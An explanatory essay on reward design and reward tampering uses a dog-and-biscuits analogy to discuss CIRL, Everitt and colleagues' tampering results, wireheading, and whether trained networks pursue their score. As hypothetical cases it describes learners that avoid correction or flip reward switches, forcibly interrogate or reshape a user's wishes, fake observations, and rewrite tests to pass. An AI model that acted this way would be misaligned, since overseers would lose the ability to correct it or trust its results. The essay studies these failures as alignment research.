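A designer who writes a reward function is telling a program what she wants, and the program can misread her too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore suggests treating the function as evidence about her goal. She wrote it with certain situations in mind, so the program should be careful about relying on it in others. For example, if one of Booth and colleagues' participants had tested her rewards only with food and water close together, those rewards would be weak evidence of what she wanted the program to do when the food is far away.

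Other researchers have tried to make it easier to write good rewards. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward function for each environment instead of one that works everywhere. A program then infers the goal behind all of these functions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) presents a tool that shows designers situations in which their rewards might fail. In tests with simulated designers, the tool did better than choosing situations at random or choosing ones that looked difficult. In one situation it found, the rewards caused a self-driving car to crash on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

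*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking a finished reward function by comparing a person's preferences between behaviours with the preferences the function implies. The check is unreliable if her stated preferences differ from her real ones.

### Fido and the biscuit tin

So far, the rewards have all come from a person. Suppose Fido discovers that he can open the tin himself. There is an argument that he is less likely to do this if he treats biscuits as evidence:

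1. A learner that wants reward gains by controlling whatever hands it out.
2. A learner that treats reward as evidence wants something else, namely what the person wants.
3. A reward that the learner has given itself is no evidence of what the person wants.
4. So a learner that treats reward as evidence gains nothing by taking control.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) examines when such arguments work. *Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the rewards. A dog that opens the biscuit tin is tampering, but one that loops through the flowerbeds isn't, because his owner does give him those biscuits.

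The first premise is broadly right. In Everitt and colleagues' main example, a program is meant to carry diamonds to a goal area, but someone has mistakenly set its rewards to give points for rocks instead. If the program visits the user, she corrects the mistake. It can also step on two switches that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. A standard reward maximiser switches both rewards to positive and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

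However, a designer can prevent this without making the program treat rewards as evidence. The program can judge its plans by the reward function it has now, so that it gains no points by changing the function later. It may then try to protect its present rewards from correction, unless it also plans as if they would never change:

| Program | What it does about its rewards | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
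| Standard reward maximiser | Changes them with the switches | Rocks and diamonds |
| Judges plans by its present rewards, foresees changes | Avoids the user and the switches | Rocks |
| Judges plans by its present rewards, ignores future changes | Neither avoids the user nor uses the switches | Diamonds |
| Treats the user's correction as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |

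Only the last program has a reason to seek the correction. The argument therefore supports expecting cooperation better than it supports the claim that nothing else prevents tampering.

### Wanting what the owner wants

The second premise describes how the designer would have to build the learner. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows her reward function. The robot does well only if it finds out what she wants, and because they share the reward, she has a reason to teach it.

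In one of their examples, the person can make two items, and the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48, but the robot starts out considering every pair of values that adds up to 1 equally likely. If she makes what she likes best, two paperclips, the robot learns only that she prefers paperclips. Its average estimate of a paperclip's value is then 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total. She loses 0.04 points on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. This works even if the robot, like Milli and Dragan's literal robot, doesn't expect her to be teaching it.

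In this game, a biscuit is valuable to the robot only for the information it provides. But the definition doesn't specify how to build such a robot. The robot's payoff depends on something it can't observe directly, so a programmer can't just connect a sensor and program the robot to maximise the reading.

### Biscuits from the wrong source

The third premise depends on whether Fido knows where a biscuit came from. If he takes one from the tin and understands that he would have got it whether or not his owner approved, the biscuit doesn't change his belief about what she wants.

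But suppose the dog thinks that all biscuits come from his owner, and that she is as reliable as Alex's parents were with their candy. Two biscuits are enough to make him almost certain that he should open the tin. He will keep opening it because he believes she wants him to, though to someone watching he looks just like a dog that wants biscuits.

Fido can't correct this error from the biscuits alone. Everitt and colleagues point out that the learner never observes the true reward, so the designer has to specify how feedback depends on it. The usual assumption that people choose more or less rationally doesn't cover feedback that the learner has tampered with.

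Fido may also make the opposite error, dismissing a genuine scolding as a mistake because he wrongly thinks his owner is careless. A learner that treats corrections as evidence can decide that a particular one is poor evidence, and its designer may not be able to overrule it just by repeating the correction. This is useful when the correction is wrong, but it gives the designer less control.

### Pressing the owner for answers

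Everitt and colleagues prove a weaker version of the conclusion. A learner that correctly treats feedback as evidence may still have one reason to influence it, which is to make it more informative about the person's goal. This requires three assumptions:

| Assumption | How it could fail in the garden |
|---|---|
| Feedback affects the world only through what the learner does | The owner's shout scares off a cat that Fido wants to chase |
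| Feedback says nothing about how the world works | Her scolding also warns him of a wasps' nest |
| Feedback is not itself part of the goal | She enjoys giving biscuits, so he should let her give more |

The desire for information is mostly welcome, because it makes the learner ask when it is unsure, but it could also make the learner ask too insistently. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a learner that forcibly interrogates its user to find out what she wants. Fido might sit in the doorway and refuse to move until his owner shows him which path she prefers. He isn't trying to change her answer, and the proof doesn't rule out this behavior.

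Fido might also change what his owner wants. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the person's goal in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game is fixed and the robot can only learn about it. Real people change their minds, and if Fido can make his owner fond of the detour, his designer has to decide whether he should serve her earlier wishes or her new ones. If he should serve the new ones, persuading her to like whatever he finds easy may be a good strategy.

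One proposal is for the learner to rely on the feedback a person would have given if it had followed some harmless policy, such as sitting quietly beside her. Whatever Fido makes her say by blocking the door then matters only if it helps him predict what she would have said otherwise. He doesn't need a model of how her feedback relates to her true wishes, though he does need to predict how she would have reacted in a situation that never happened. But he may ignore a correction that she makes only because of something he did.

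Learners can also tamper with their own observations. A self-driving car might find a bug that makes it appear to have arrived when it hasn't moved. Better feedback about where its passengers want to go wouldn't solve this, so Everitt and colleagues propose basing rewards on what the program believes about the world, not on its latest observation.

### Rewards as evidence in the brain

Some rewards, such as the sweetness of sugar, come from no teacher. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, proposes that these innate reward signals are also evidence, which the mind uses to learn about *basic value*, the quantity it is really trying to obtain. Similarly, we use the image on the retina to judge how far away things are, but we are interested in the things rather than the image.

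If this is right, a rational person has no reason to *wirehead* (artificially stimulate her own reward signals). Doing so would give her misleading evidence, which she could discount like an optical illusion once she knew its source.

Standard learning algorithms take rewards at face value. Temporal-difference learning, the usual model of how the brain learns from rewards, increases the estimated value of a situation whenever the reward is better than expected. De Font-Reaulx notes that the algorithm still learns the correct values if the rewards are right on average. It fails if they are systematically misleading, as when the goal is health but sugar tastes good.

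An artificially produced reward is misleading in this way. A learner that uses only this algorithm would therefore come to value the button that produces the reward, even if we call the reward evidence. To resist, it would also have to recognise where the reward came from and correct for it. People can do this to some extent. For example, they may want a doughnut less after reading how many calories it has.

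### What a trained network comes to pursue

The same distinction applies to neural networks. RLHF uses people's comparisons as evidence about what they like when training the reward model, but then uses the reward model's scores as ordinary rewards when training the language model. Even if a designer thinks of the whole process as learning from evidence, the language model may not treat its scores as evidence. We can't apply the argument about the tin to the language model until we know what it has learned to pursue.

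Some AI safety researchers object to the textbook description of a reinforcement learning agent as something that tries to maximise reward. They argue that this describes the training algorithm and not necessarily the network it produces. In COACH, for example, a biscuit makes Fido more likely to repeat what he has just done, but the update doesn't require him to want biscuits or even know that they exist. If he always gets one for entering the house, he may come to like entering the house. As long as the biscuits and the house always go together, training doesn't favour wanting one over wanting the other.

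A dog that likes the house might even avoid the tin if he can foresee that eating from it would turn him into a dog that never leaves it. If he never eats from it, training can't reinforce the habit. Proofs that a learner will find the behaviour with the highest reward usually assume that it tries everything often enough, which real learners don't.

This argument is strongest for methods such as COACH, which directly adjust how likely each action is. It doesn't apply to programs such as VI-TAMER, which calculate how to earn the most predicted reward.

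Critics reply that rewards and tasks rarely match so perfectly. If the owner sometimes rewards the wrong thing, a dog that follows the biscuits will get more of them than a dog that goes home, and training will gradually favour the first dog. Booth and colleagues' results support this reply. About half of their experts wrote rewards that diverged from the task, even though they had only four numbers to choose.

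Language models also differ from dogs in having read a great deal about tests, grades and rewards before reinforcement learning starts, which weakens the argument. A model can therefore consider from the start of this training what would get a high score, and if this helps, training will reinforce it. The model may still acquire other goals at the same time, so the reply shows only that training could produce a network that pursues its score.

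To find out what a network pursues, researchers can separate the score from the task. They could give it a programming problem and let it choose between solving the problem for no score and changing the tests so that they always pass. If it changes the tests, it may be pursuing the score, but it may also have misread its instructions, as Fido did with the tin, and concluded that the user only wanted the tests to pass. The researchers could tell it plainly that the user wants a working program and doesn't care about the score. A network that had misunderstood should now solve the problem. If it still changes the tests when it believes nobody will notice, misunderstanding is no longer a good explanation.
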